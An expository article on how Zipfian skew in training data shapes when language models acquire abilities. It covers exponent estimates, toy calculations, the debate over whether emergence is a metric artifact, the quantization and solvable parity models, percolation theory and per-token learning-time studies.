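# Zipfian data and the emergence of capabilities during training

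## Zipf's law, the skew exponent and what counts as sudden learning

Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency in a long text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, counting from the most common word. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of slightly over a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Most of the vocabulary occurs only once or a few times.

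Large language models learn from text of this kind by predicting what comes next. During training they see a few words, facts and kinds of problem often, and the rest rarely. Researchers have studied how this imbalance affects when a model acquires an ability and whether it does so gradually or suddenly. In some experiments, skewed data lets a model learn something that it fails to learn from balanced data, but in others the skew only delays learning.

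### The law and its exponent

For N items, the general form of the law gives the item of rank r the probability

$$p_r = \frac{r^{-s}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k^{-s}}$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The skew exponent s sets the degree of imbalance. At s = 0 all items are equally common. Words in many languages have an s of about 1, and larger values pile more of the probability onto the head (the few most frequent items) and thin out the tail of rare ones. On a graph of frequency against rank with both axes logarithmic, the law is a straight line of slope −s, and most people check it by looking for that line.

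George Kingsley Zipf, an American linguist, described the pattern in 1932 and never claimed to have found it first. The French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published it in 1916, and the physicist Edward Condon in 1928. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot later added a second parameter, q, to give the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, in which probability is proportional to 1/(r + q)^s. A positive q flattens the head and barely changes the far tail. This helps fit data such as the Brown Corpus, where "and", at rank 3, is almost a quarter more common than the plain law predicts from the count for "the".

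### How well real text fits

For decades the evidence for Zipf's law consisted mostly of plots of a dozen texts or fewer. In *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015) fitted one-parameter versions of the law to each of 31,075 English texts from Project Gutenberg, an archive of digitized books. They then tested whether the word counts, including those for words that occur only once, could plausibly have come from the fitted distribution. The version with an exact power law between rank and frequency passed for about 40% of the texts, and the version with an exact power law in the number of words that share each frequency passed for about 15%. The two versions agree for common words but differ for rare ones. Nearly half the texts failed both tests.

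That result is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because the test allowed no adjustment at either end of the curve, and even a small misfit shows up in a long text. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls the law "a stylized fact", which seems about right. But the departures matter for rare items. *Beyond the Zipf-Mandelbrot law in quantitative linguistics* describes a corpus of 2,606 books in which the curve bends at high ranks into a second, steeper power law with an exponent close to 3, though that figure comes from a fitted formula and the corpus was too small to show the steep part in full. Doubling an item's rank halves its frequency when s = 1 but divides it by eight when s = 3.

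Authors write the exponent in several ways that are easy to confuse. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues count how many words occur exactly n times, a number that falls off as n^(−β), with β = 1 + 1/s. So s = 1/(β − 1), and a larger β means *less* skew. Among the texts that passed their rank-frequency test, β averaged 2.02 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which puts s at about 0.98 for the average text and between roughly 0.84 and 1.18 for most of them. Machine learning papers often use α for s, but in some the exponent is α + 1, so α = 0.5 means s = 1.5. Researchers can also estimate s indirectly from Heaps' law, the observation that the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of its length. In theory that power is 1/s. Dębowski gives a typical value of 0.8 for novel-sized texts, which implies s = 1.25, but direct fits give about 1, so exponents quoted to two decimal places should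 be treated with some caution.

Language models add a complication because a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Byte-pair encoding, the most widely used method, starts from characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, adding one token to the vocabulary each time. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, measured the fitted exponent on a set of film reviews and found that it moves towards 1 as the merges accumulate. They also explain that the fit is worst at the extremes because grammar forces heavy use of the few most common words, while chance strongly affects the counts of the rarest words, many of which occur only once.

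He, Zeng and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, measured how straight the line is rather than its slope, using R², which is 1 for a perfect line. In their English data, R² rose from 0.69 with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens to 0.94 with 40,000 to 50,000, and the plots for small vocabularies were visibly curved. *Linguistic Laws Meet Protein Sequences* (2024) reports that byte-pair tokens of English match the law at every vocabulary size tested. The two results may be compatible, because the 2024 paper measured the slope, and a curved plot can have an average slope near −1. The fit worsens again with very large vocabularies. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) found that a vocabulary of a million tokens, many of them whole phrases, gave a plot with two power laws joined at a bend.

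He and colleagues go further and argue that models work best when their tokens follow Zipf's law. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, with different vocabularies and scored them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 70.1 at 2,000 tokens to 81.4 at 30,000, then slipped to 80.2 at 50,000. This is weak evidence about skew itself, because a larger vocabulary also shortens the sequences the model processes and leaves more words whole. In addition, the vocabulary with the straightest plot of token frequency against rank (40,000 tokens) did not get the best score.

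### Frequencies that people count and frequencies that they assume

Anyone with the corpus can count how often each word or token occurs. In principle, the same is true of named entities such as people, towns and companies, although a power law for words does not guarantee one for names. Skills and tasks can't be counted this way, because nobody has a list of the separate abilities that a body of text draws on, and one sentence may draw on several at once. Theories that give skills a Zipfian distribution therefore assume it rather than measure it.

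Dębowski describes one of the simplest models of this sort, the Santa Fe process. Each token pairs a number, drawn from a Zipfian distribution, with a bit that is fixed for that number and stands for a fact. A reader can only guess the bit the first time a number appears, but knows it every time after that. Learning the source therefore means collecting facts in rough order of frequency. The model assumes that these frequencies are Zipfian.

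Word statistics alone don't justify the premise. Typing at random, with the space bar included, also produces "words" with nearly Zipfian frequencies, though no facts or skills lie behind them. For a 26-letter alphabet with all characters equally likely, a formula that Berman and Stapleton quote gives an exponent of ln 27/ln 26, or about 1.01.

### A thousand items at three levels of skew

A small calculation shows what to expect if the premise does hold. Suppose that the training data consists of 1,000 separate items, that each training step draws one of them at random, and that a model has learned an item once it has seen it 100 times. The item of rank r turns up once in every 1/p_r draws on average, so the expected wait until it is ready is

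$$T_r = \frac{100}{p_r} = 100\, r^{s} \sum_{k=1}^{1000} k^{-s}$$

The sum is 1,000 at s = 0, and every item is ready after 100,000 draws. It falls to about 7.49 at s = 1 and about 2.55 at s = 1.5.

| Skew exponent s | Draws until rank 1 is ready | Rank 100 | Rank 1,000 | Break-even rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 1 | about 750 | about 75,000 | about 750,000 | about 134 |
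| 1.5 | about 255 | about 255,000 | about 8 million | about 54 |

Skew speeds up learning only for items more frequent than the one at the break-even rank. Setting T_r equal to the 100,000 draws of the uniform case gives this rank as r = (1000/Σk^(−s))^(1/s). At s = 1, the 133 or so most frequent items are learned sooner than they would be from balanced data, and the other 867 or so are learned later. At s = 1.5, only about 53 items are learned sooner, and the least frequent item takes about 80 times as long as it would without skew.

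In this toy setting, skew also makes the overall curve rise gradually instead of suddenly. With uniform data, the items are all learned at around 100,000 draws, give or take about 10% by chance, so the number learned stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. With s = 1, the number learned grows linearly, by one item every 750 draws.

The model's score depends on the test distribution, which is how often each item appears in the test. After 100,000 draws at s = 1, the model has learned 133 items. It scores 13% on a test that weights every item equally and 73% on a test with the same item frequencies as the training data. At s = 1.5, the two scores are 5% and 92%.

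This arithmetic assumes that the model learns each item independently, so a draw of rank 1 neither helps nor hinders learning rank 1,000. If common items help with rare ones, as some experiments on multi-step composition suggest, the waits for rare items get shorter and the break-even rank moves outwards, perhaps past the last item. If items compete for capacity in the model, rare items fare worse than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that every item has the same threshold and that the model forgets nothing. Later experiments test the independence assumption, and the table is the baseline for interpreting their results.

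### Emergence, and whether the ruler creates it

Researchers call a sharp rise in a measured ability *emergence*. The term became common in comparisons between models of different sizes. In the usual definition, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats, an ability is emergent when models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Researchers also use the word for a sharp rise during the training of a single model, often after a plateau, when the score barely moves. This second sense matters more for the effects of skewed data.

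Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps came from the choice of metric. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error in predicting text (its loss) falls smoothly as a power of its size. The probability p of getting a single token right then rises smoothly too, since p = exp(−loss). Suppose an addition problem is marked correct only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden gain in ability, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small test sets make the apparent jump look sharper. At p = 0.2, accuracy is about 0.0003, which a test of 1,000 questions will usually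 record as zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent, but assume independence as an approximation. They checked the predictions on four models of the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced accuracy with the number of token edits needed to correct the answer, performance improved steadily instead of jumping, and with enough extra test questions even the smallest model scored above chance. They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of them used one of two all-or-nothing metrics: exact match with the target, or whether the correct option received the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those metrics. A more informative check kept the tasks and models the same and changed the metric.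 Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on certain multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

One reply is that an all-or-nothing metric is the right one for some tasks. Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, has argued this for arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Partial credit can be odd there. If the correct sum is 2,278, a model that answers 9,278 has three of its four digits right but is off by 7,000. On this argument, the sharp curve is useful even if the underlying change is smooth.

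The main empirical reply comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, tested them at regular intervals on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the scores against training loss. Scores on eight sets improved from the start. Scores on the other four (examination questions and mathematical word problems, in English and in Chinese) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then began to rise. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two examination sets with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the same point, and then rose. The Brier score fell gradually before that point, but not below 0.75, the value for a model that gives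 all four options equal probability.

So changing the metric does not remove every plateau. But Du and colleagues found something closer to a bend than a jump, since they say performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold. Their figure of 2.2 is specific to their corpus and tokenizer, because loss values from different training sets are not directly comparable.

Other work suggests the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random starting point. On addition problems longer than those in training, their results fall into two clusters, whether measured by exact match or by a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures during training. Schaeffer and colleagues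 limited their claim to previously reported abilities and wrote that language models might still display emergent ones.

Averaging over many items can also hide sudden learning, just as a harsh metric can make gradual learning look sudden. In the example of the 1,000 items, each item goes from unknown to known at its hundredth exposure, yet at s = 1 the total number known rises in a straight line. A model's loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each item abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that emergence may be real under a theory of this kind, in which skills are discrete and power-law distributed, if the theory's strong assumptions about the data hold.

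## Sparse parity tasks drawn from a power law

The quantization model is a theory of this kind. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain how a language model's average loss can fall smoothly with scale while particular abilities appear suddenly. They first tried the idea on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task for which they chose the skills and their frequencies.

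### The parity task

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few of the bits, and the learner has to discover from examples which ones. The multitask version mixes many such problems in one training set. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is a 1, and the position of that 1 identifies the task. Random task bits follow.

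Suppose there are three tasks and eight task bits. The answer to task 1 depends on positions 1, 4 and 6, the answer to task 2 on positions 2, 3 and 7, and the answer to task 3 on positions 3, 5 and 8. One input might be

010 10110010

The control bits, 010, select task 2. Positions 2, 3 and 7 of the task bits hold 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is 0. With control bits 001, the same task bits would give the answer 1, because positions 3, 5 and 8 hold 1, 0 and 0.

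A learner that has found two of the three positions still does no better than guessing, since the missing bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. This makes a plateau likely. Michaud and colleagues picked each task's positions at random, so the positions for one task give no information about those for another. The thousand-item calculation assumed that a model learns each item independently, and that assumption holds here almost by construction.

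The main experiment had 500 tasks and 100 task bits, three of which mattered for each task. The tasks followed a Zipfian distribution with s = 1.4, so the most common task supplied about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Small networks with a single hidden layer were trained on this mixture. On each task, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order from the most common task to the rarest, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. The pattern was the same when the number of neurons or training examples varied, and each task had a rough threshold below which the network failed to learn it.

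### From many jumps to one smooth curve

The theory makes three assumptions. Prediction breaks down into separate skills ("quanta"), each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the skills in order of how much each one reduces the loss. The frequencies with which the skills are needed to predict the data follow a power law.

Let p_k be the fraction of examples that need the skill of rank k. It follows Zipf's law as before, except that the list of skills has no end, so the denominator becomes

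$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j^{-s}$$

Suppose also that each example needs just one skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the n most frequent skills, the only avoidable loss comes from examples that need one of the others. Replacing the sum over those skills with an integral gives

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{(s-1)\,\zeta(s)}\; n^{-(s-1)}$$

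So the avoidable loss falls as a power of the number of skills learned. The next step is to work out how many skills a given model or dataset allows.

For model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can hold is then proportional to its parameter count N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−(s−1)). For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number τ of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from a dataset of D examples therefore satisfies D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−s), the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/s), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−(s−1)/s). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn skill k is proportional to 1/p_k.

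When s = 1.5, a model trained on ten times the data learns 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, times as many skills, and its avoidable loss is multiplied by 4.6^(−0.5), or about 0.46. The digits match because avoidable loss is proportional to n/D in this theory, so with ten times the data its multiplier is always a tenth of the multiplier for skills.

| Skew exponent s | Skills learned, with 10 times the data | Avoidable loss, with 10 times the data | Avoidable loss, with 10 times the parameters |
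|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | × 8.1 | × 0.81 | × 0.79 |
| 1.5 | × 4.6 | × 0.46 | × 0.32 |
| 2 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | × 0.10 |

A more skewed distribution makes the loss fall faster, but the model learns fewer new skills for the same increase in data. As in the thousand-item example, the test distribution determines which effect matters more.

The jumps disappear from the average because each one is small. Learning the skill of rank k removes about (s − 1)/k of the remaining avoidable loss and takes about s/k more data than learning the skill before it. At s = 1.5, the hundredth skill removes 0.5% of the remaining avoidable loss after 1.5% more data, which is too small a step to see on an ordinary loss curve.

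A benchmark, by contrast, may draw on only a few skills. Its score jumps if those skills have similar frequencies, because a model learns them at about the same time, and rises gradually if their frequencies are far apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could therefore forecast when a model will gain an ability by estimating how often the ability is needed in the training data, though that requires knowing which skills to count.

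### An earlier model based on memorisation

The data exponent is older than the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived it for a learner that memorises every labelled item it sees and makes mistakes only on items it has never seen. After n examples, its expected error is

$$E_n = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

which is the chance that item i comes up next, multiplied by the chance that it has not come up before, added over all items. For a Zipfian distribution with s above 1, this falls as n^(−(s−1)/s).

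Hutter wanted to explain why experiments with neural networks had found exponents below 1/2, when the error of statistical models with a fixed number of parameters typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1). In his model, exponents below 1/2 correspond to s between 1 and 2. If a fixed number of items are equally common, the error falls exponentially rather than as a power law. If the frequencies fall off exponentially with rank, which is more skewed than any Zipfian distribution, the error falls as roughly 1/n. A power-law learning curve is therefore not enough to show that the data are Zipfian, although in this model a small exponent suggests that they are.

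Michaud and colleagues say Hutter's model is arguably the closest earlier work to theirs. Their theory requires many examples to learn a skill instead of one, which makes the predicted curve less noisy, and they add model size and experiments on real networks. Both theories treat the data as a list of unrelated items, whereas *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) combines Zipfian frequencies with a grammar.

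### Where the parity networks depart from the formulas

The trained networks matched the theory's general picture better than its exponents. At s = 1.4, the time to learn a task grew as p_k^(−0.81) rather than as 1/p_k, so a task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. As a result, the average loss fell as a power law in training steps with an exponent of about 0.45, compared with the 0.29 predicted by the theory.

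Across several values of s, the number of tasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/s) with the amount of data D, but when the skew was mild the loss fell considerably faster than predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped each run at its lowest average test loss, before the network had learned some of the tasks it could have learned. The exponent for model size was lower than predicted at mild skew and higher at strong skew. The researchers suggest that extra neurons make training easier as well as adding capacity.

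The 0.81 figure is the most relevant one for the effect of skew, because it shows that the network learned rare skills sooner than it would have if the skills were independent, even though the task was designed to keep them separate. Michaud and colleagues do not explain why. They trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. This may have helped the network learn the rare tasks, but their experiment did not isolate Adam's effect.

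### A version that can be solved exactly

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills suddenly and in order of frequency. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived both features from gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss.

Their model comes with a ready-made function for each parity task. The function for task k outputs the correct parity, as +1 or −1, when the control bits name task k, and outputs 0 otherwise. All that the model has to learn is how strongly to use each function. This strength, R_k, is the product of two parameters, a_k and b_k, in imitation of a network with two layers, and its target value is S. If the two parameters start out equal and small, gradient descent with learning rate η gives

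$$\frac{dR_k}{dT} = 2\eta\, p_k\, R_k\,(S - R_k)$$

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta\, p_k S\, T}}$$

The solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The update to a_k is proportional to b_k and vice versa, so the strength barely changes while both are tiny, which produces the plateau. As either one grows, it speeds up the other, and the strength climbs quickly until it nears S and little error remains. If each strength were a single parameter, progress would be fastest at the beginning and there would be no plateau.

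In the solution, p_k appears only in a product with the training time T, so a rare skill follows the same curve as a common one, stretched in time by 1/p_k. If every strength starts at a millionth of its target, and the rise is measured from 5% to 95% of the target, the rise lasts about half as long as the plateau before it for every skill. For example, if skill 1 has a plateau of 1,000 steps and a rise of 540, then at s = 1.5 skill 4, which is eight times rarer, has a plateau of 8,000 steps and a rise of about 4,300. In this model, skew determines when each skill is acquired, while how sharp the rise looks relative to the plateau depends on how small the starting strengths are.

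With all the skills added together, Nam and colleagues obtain the same exponents as the earlier theories: the loss falls as the power −(s−1)/s of training time or data, and as the power −(s−1) of model size. They prove these results with constants and error bounds, and add one for compute, which they define as training time multiplied by model size. If both grow in the best proportion, the loss falls as

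$$C^{-(s-1)/(s+1)}$$

For a given amount of compute, the best balance between model size and training time is to train just long enough for the model to learn the rarest skill it has room for. At s = 1.5, ten times the compute should go into about 4 times as many training steps and 2.5 times as many parameters, which reduces the loss by about 37%.

A real network has to discover each parity rule rather than start with ready-made functions. To account for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single task and used it to fit one constant each for training time, data and width. Discovery slowed learning by a factor of 22, took about 800 examples, and used about four hidden neurons. They then kept those constants fixed and predicted when a network would learn each of five tasks drawn with s = 1.6. The fifth task is about 13 times rarer than the first, so its learning curve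 should be the first task's curve stretched in time by that factor. The predicted curves rose at about the right points for all five tasks, whether they varied training time, data or width. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on five tasks with s = 1.9. The time for the kth skill to reach 5% of its target grew as k^s, as the theory predicts.

That is a good result for a single fitted constant per curve, though five unrelated tasks are an easy case. But the network took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and each follows a sigmoid at its own pace. With too few examples of a rare task, the network also learned less of it than the model predicts, and the change with more data was more abrupt. Nam and colleagues speculate that the network treats a handful of rare examples as noise in the common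 tasks. If so, common skills hindered the learning of rare ones, which violates independence in the opposite direction from the 0.81 that Michaud and colleagues found. It is hard to say what accounts for the difference, because the two experiments used different numbers of tasks, different loss functions and, for the runs that track training time, different optimizers (Nam and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent for their two-layer network).

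### Looking for skills in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also applied the theory to text, using Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh and largest model, which did not fit this trend. If the theory is right, this exponent means that the frequencies of skills in text follow a power law with s = 1.083.

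The losses on individual tokens give only partial support to the idea of discrete skills. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it does in the parity task, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first sort of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many. Predicting a polygenic token would require several skills, each learned at a different scale. But a gradual fall in loss looks the same whether a token depends on many discrete skills or there are no discrete skills at all. The sharp drops are not conclusive either, because there was only one training run at each size and some of the drops could be noise. Michaud and colleagues concede that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. These results also leave open whether models acquire abilities in order of frequency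 during a real training run.

To estimate how often text uses each skill, Michaud et al. tried to sort a model's predictions into skills automatically. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the passage. For each token they computed the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect that prediction. Predictions that rely on the same mechanism in the model should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many of the groups were coherent, such as one made up of different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

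They then ranked the groups by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, so s was about 1.24, compared with the expected 1.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and describe the result as very roughly compatible with the theory.

This is weak evidence. In simulations with artificial clusters, the method's estimates were off by around 0.2. The theory's predictions depend on s − 1, and that error is more than twice the value of 0.083 that the measurement was meant to confirm. Any slope between 1.04 and 1.44 would fit the measurement, which allows exponents for model size from 0.04 to 0.44. On a parity network with a known exponent of 1.4, the method returned about 1.1. If it also underestimated the exponent for text, the true value would be even further from 1.083.

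The slope could also come from token frequencies. In most of the groups, all the examples have the same token as the answer. Michaud and colleagues argue that such groups usually reflect a coherent reason for predicting that token, and their examples partly support this. But token frequencies are roughly Zipfian, so groups built largely around single tokens could have a slope near −1 even if skills were distributed quite differently.

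### Why an exponent near 1 is a boundary case

The formulas fail for word frequencies, which have an s of about 1. The exponents for size, data and compute all contain the factor s − 1, so the predicted improvement shrinks to zero as s approaches 1.

The reason is that rare skills account for a larger share of uses as s falls toward 1. On an infinite list of skills with s = 1.5, the 50,000 most frequent account for about 99.7% of all uses. At s = 1.1 they account for only about 68%, so a model that has learned all of them still fails on nearly a third of examples. At s = 1 the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no probability distribution over an infinite list can follow this power law.

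A finite list avoids this problem, but then the loss does not follow a power law. Suppose there are a million skills with s = 1. The number learned grows in proportion to the data, and each tenfold increase in data removes the same amount of loss, about 16% of the starting value, until the list runs out. On logarithmic axes, this curve bends downwards instead of forming a straight line. Nam and colleagues found a milder effect with s = 1.1 and 50,000 skills, where their simulated loss departed visibly from the predicted power law and they had to add a correction for the length of the list.

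An s just above 1 gives small exponents, which is consistent with the slow improvement of language models with scale. But it also makes the theory hard to check, because moving s from 1.05 to 1.10 doubles the exponent for model size, and word counts are far too imprecise to distinguish such values. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues found values of roughly 0.84 to 1.18 for most well-fitting English texts. At the low end of that range the infinite-list theory has no solution, while at the high end loss falls as D^(−0.15). Skills also need not have the same exponent as words.

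### Why skills might follow a power law at all

All these models assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, without explaining why. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the power law from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how random links join things into clusters.

Brill models every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both, and the model assumes that such links occur at random with probability p. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is a region of the data that a single rule covers. Brill identifies these clusters with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. When p is small, all the clusters are finite. Above a critical value of p, a giant cluster appears, one rule covers most of the data, and learning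 consists of fitting that rule more and more finely. At the critical value, there are clusters of all sizes, and the number of clusters of size z falls as a power of z. On a grid of six or more dimensions, that number is proportional to z^(−5/2).

From this, Brill concludes that the size of the cluster of rank k is proportional to k^(−2), so s = 2, well above the value near 1 for words. An exponent of 2 implies that loss falls as 1/N with model size N and as D^(−1/2) with the amount of data D, if each cluster's rule is easy enough to learn.

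The step from sizes to ranks looks doubtful, however. Brill ranks clusters by the probability that a randomly chosen *point* belongs to a cluster of size z or more, which falls as z^(−1/2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as z^(−3/2). Solving for z then gives a size proportional to k^(−2/3), so s is 2/3, below the boundary at 1 instead of above it. Brill's simulations could not have revealed the difference, because they grew each cluster from a random starting point, and a random point is more likely to belong to a large cluster.

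Taken at face value, s = 2 also predicts faster improvement than language models have shown. Brill compares this prediction with the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Besiroglu and colleagues later re-estimated them as 0.35 and 0.37. Brill suggests that a model's effective capacity may grow more slowly than its number of parameters, which could lower the predicted size exponent from 1 to about 0.39. For the data exponent, Brill suggests that there may still be room for more efficient learning. Alternatively, the theory may have the wrong exponent.

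The same figures are a problem for the quantization model, which predicts that if the exponent for size is x, the exponent for data is x/(1 + x), whatever the value of s. An x of 0.34 gives 0.25, close to the original 0.28, but an x of 0.35 gives 0.26, well below the revised 0.37. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several earlier studies and judged them too messy to settle the matter.

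Brill's account also needs p to be near its critical value but includes no mechanism that pushes it there. Brill argues instead that the datasets people bother to train on would tend to be near that value, because far below it a model can only memorise, and far above it the single rule depends on too many dimensions to learn efficiently. So far the tests have used simulated clusters and a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts each value from the closest known example, rather than neural networks or natural data. In those simulations the loss on a cluster declined gradually as more of its points were added to the training data, so even if percolation explained why some skills are common and others rare, it would not explain why a model learns any of them suddenly.

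## Whether real training runs learn in order of frequency

The parity networks learned common tasks before rare ones, and learned each task abruptly. Both results could come from the experiment's design, because the researchers chose the frequencies, made every task equally hard and kept the tasks unrelated. In real text, rare skills may also be harder or build on other skills. A model could then learn common skills first because of these differences rather than because of frequency.

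### A learning time for every token

The largest test so far follows single tokens through training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. Along the way they recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set. A token here means one occurrence in one passage, so two appearances of "bank" count separately. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

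$$\ell_i(t) \approx c_i + \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i (t-\tau_i)}}$$

where t is the training step, c_i is the loss after the drop, Δ_i is the size of the drop and λ_i is its sharpness. The learning time, τ_i, is the midpoint of the drop. If a token's loss falls from 6 to 1 and passes 3.5 at step 20,000, its learning time is 20,000. With λ = 0.001, the middle 80% of that drop takes about 4,400 steps.

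On average, models learn common tokens sooner than rare ones. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their frequency in the corpus, the mean learning time was lowest for the most common tokens and rose, with small fluctuations, towards the rarest. They didn't fit a formula to this trend, so it doesn't show whether a token ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. A token's frequency is also only a stand-in for the frequency of the skill needed to predict it. For example, predicting "the" in the middle of an obscure quotation takes knowledge that is useful almost nowhere else.

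The learning times also account for the shape of the loss curve. Each token contributes to the fall in average loss mainly around its own learning time. Wang and colleagues lined up all the drops at their midpoints and averaged them into one standard pulse, g. With p(τ) as the distribution of learning times, the average loss should fall at a rate of about

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(t-\tau)\, d\tau$$

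This amounts to placing a copy of the pulse at every token's learning time and adding up the copies. The sum closely matched the measured rate, both for training steps and when the variable was instead the amount of data (50 runs) or the size of the model (60 runs). The pulse is short compared with the whole run, so the distribution of learning times largely determines the curve. Many tokens are learned early and progressively fewer are learned later, roughly as a power law, and the loss falls accordingly.

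Some of this agreement is automatic, since the average of many good fits has to reproduce the average loss. The fact that a single pulse can replace all the individual ones is more informative, because it means tokens differ mainly in when the model learns them.

The evidence that the loss on each token drops abruptly is weaker. The formula allows only one drop per token, and it gives that drop a midpoint whether the loss fell slowly or suddenly. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes. The formula would fit a token like that with a single wide drop.

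The pulses also conflict with the solvable parity model of Nam and colleagues, in which rarity lengthens both a skill's plateau and its rise by the same factor. Wang and colleagues found that pulses were about equally wide whether the learning time was early or late. If rarity alone had delayed the late tokens, their drops should have taken longer. Perhaps many late tokens depend on something the model has to learn first, and the model learns them quickly after that.

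### Changing the frequencies directly

Several other properties of a token are associated with late learning. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and web pages first, then tokens from mathematics, then tokens from code. It also learned tokens earlier if it could predict them from a few preceding words than if it needed a long context. Wang and colleagues report these trends separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the frequency effect would remain among tokens that need the same amount of context.

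A synthetic task allowed more control. A network had to evaluate arithmetic expressions of length 1 to 10 and give the remainder after division by 23. In one training set, all ten lengths were equally common. The network still learned the expressions in order from shortest to longest, so an order of learning can arise without differences in frequency. In a second training set, the lengths followed a power law with s = 2, which cut the share of the longest expressions from 10% to about 0.65%. For the 5,955 test expressions whose learning times fell within the observed part of both runs, the orders of learning in the two runs had a correlation of 0.87.

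Wang and colleagues conclude that the broad order of learning is stable when the training mixture changes. But their power law made the easy expressions the common ones, so frequency and difficulty both favored learning those first. A mixture dominated by long expressions would have been a stricter test.

Wang and colleagues found that extra examples of an expression helped only when the network was already close to learning it. They took partly trained networks and moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from expressions learned early to a narrow band of others, chosen by when an earlier run had learned them. When the band was just ahead of the network's current stage, training reached a set target 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. Bands far ahead made little difference over the next 10,000 steps.

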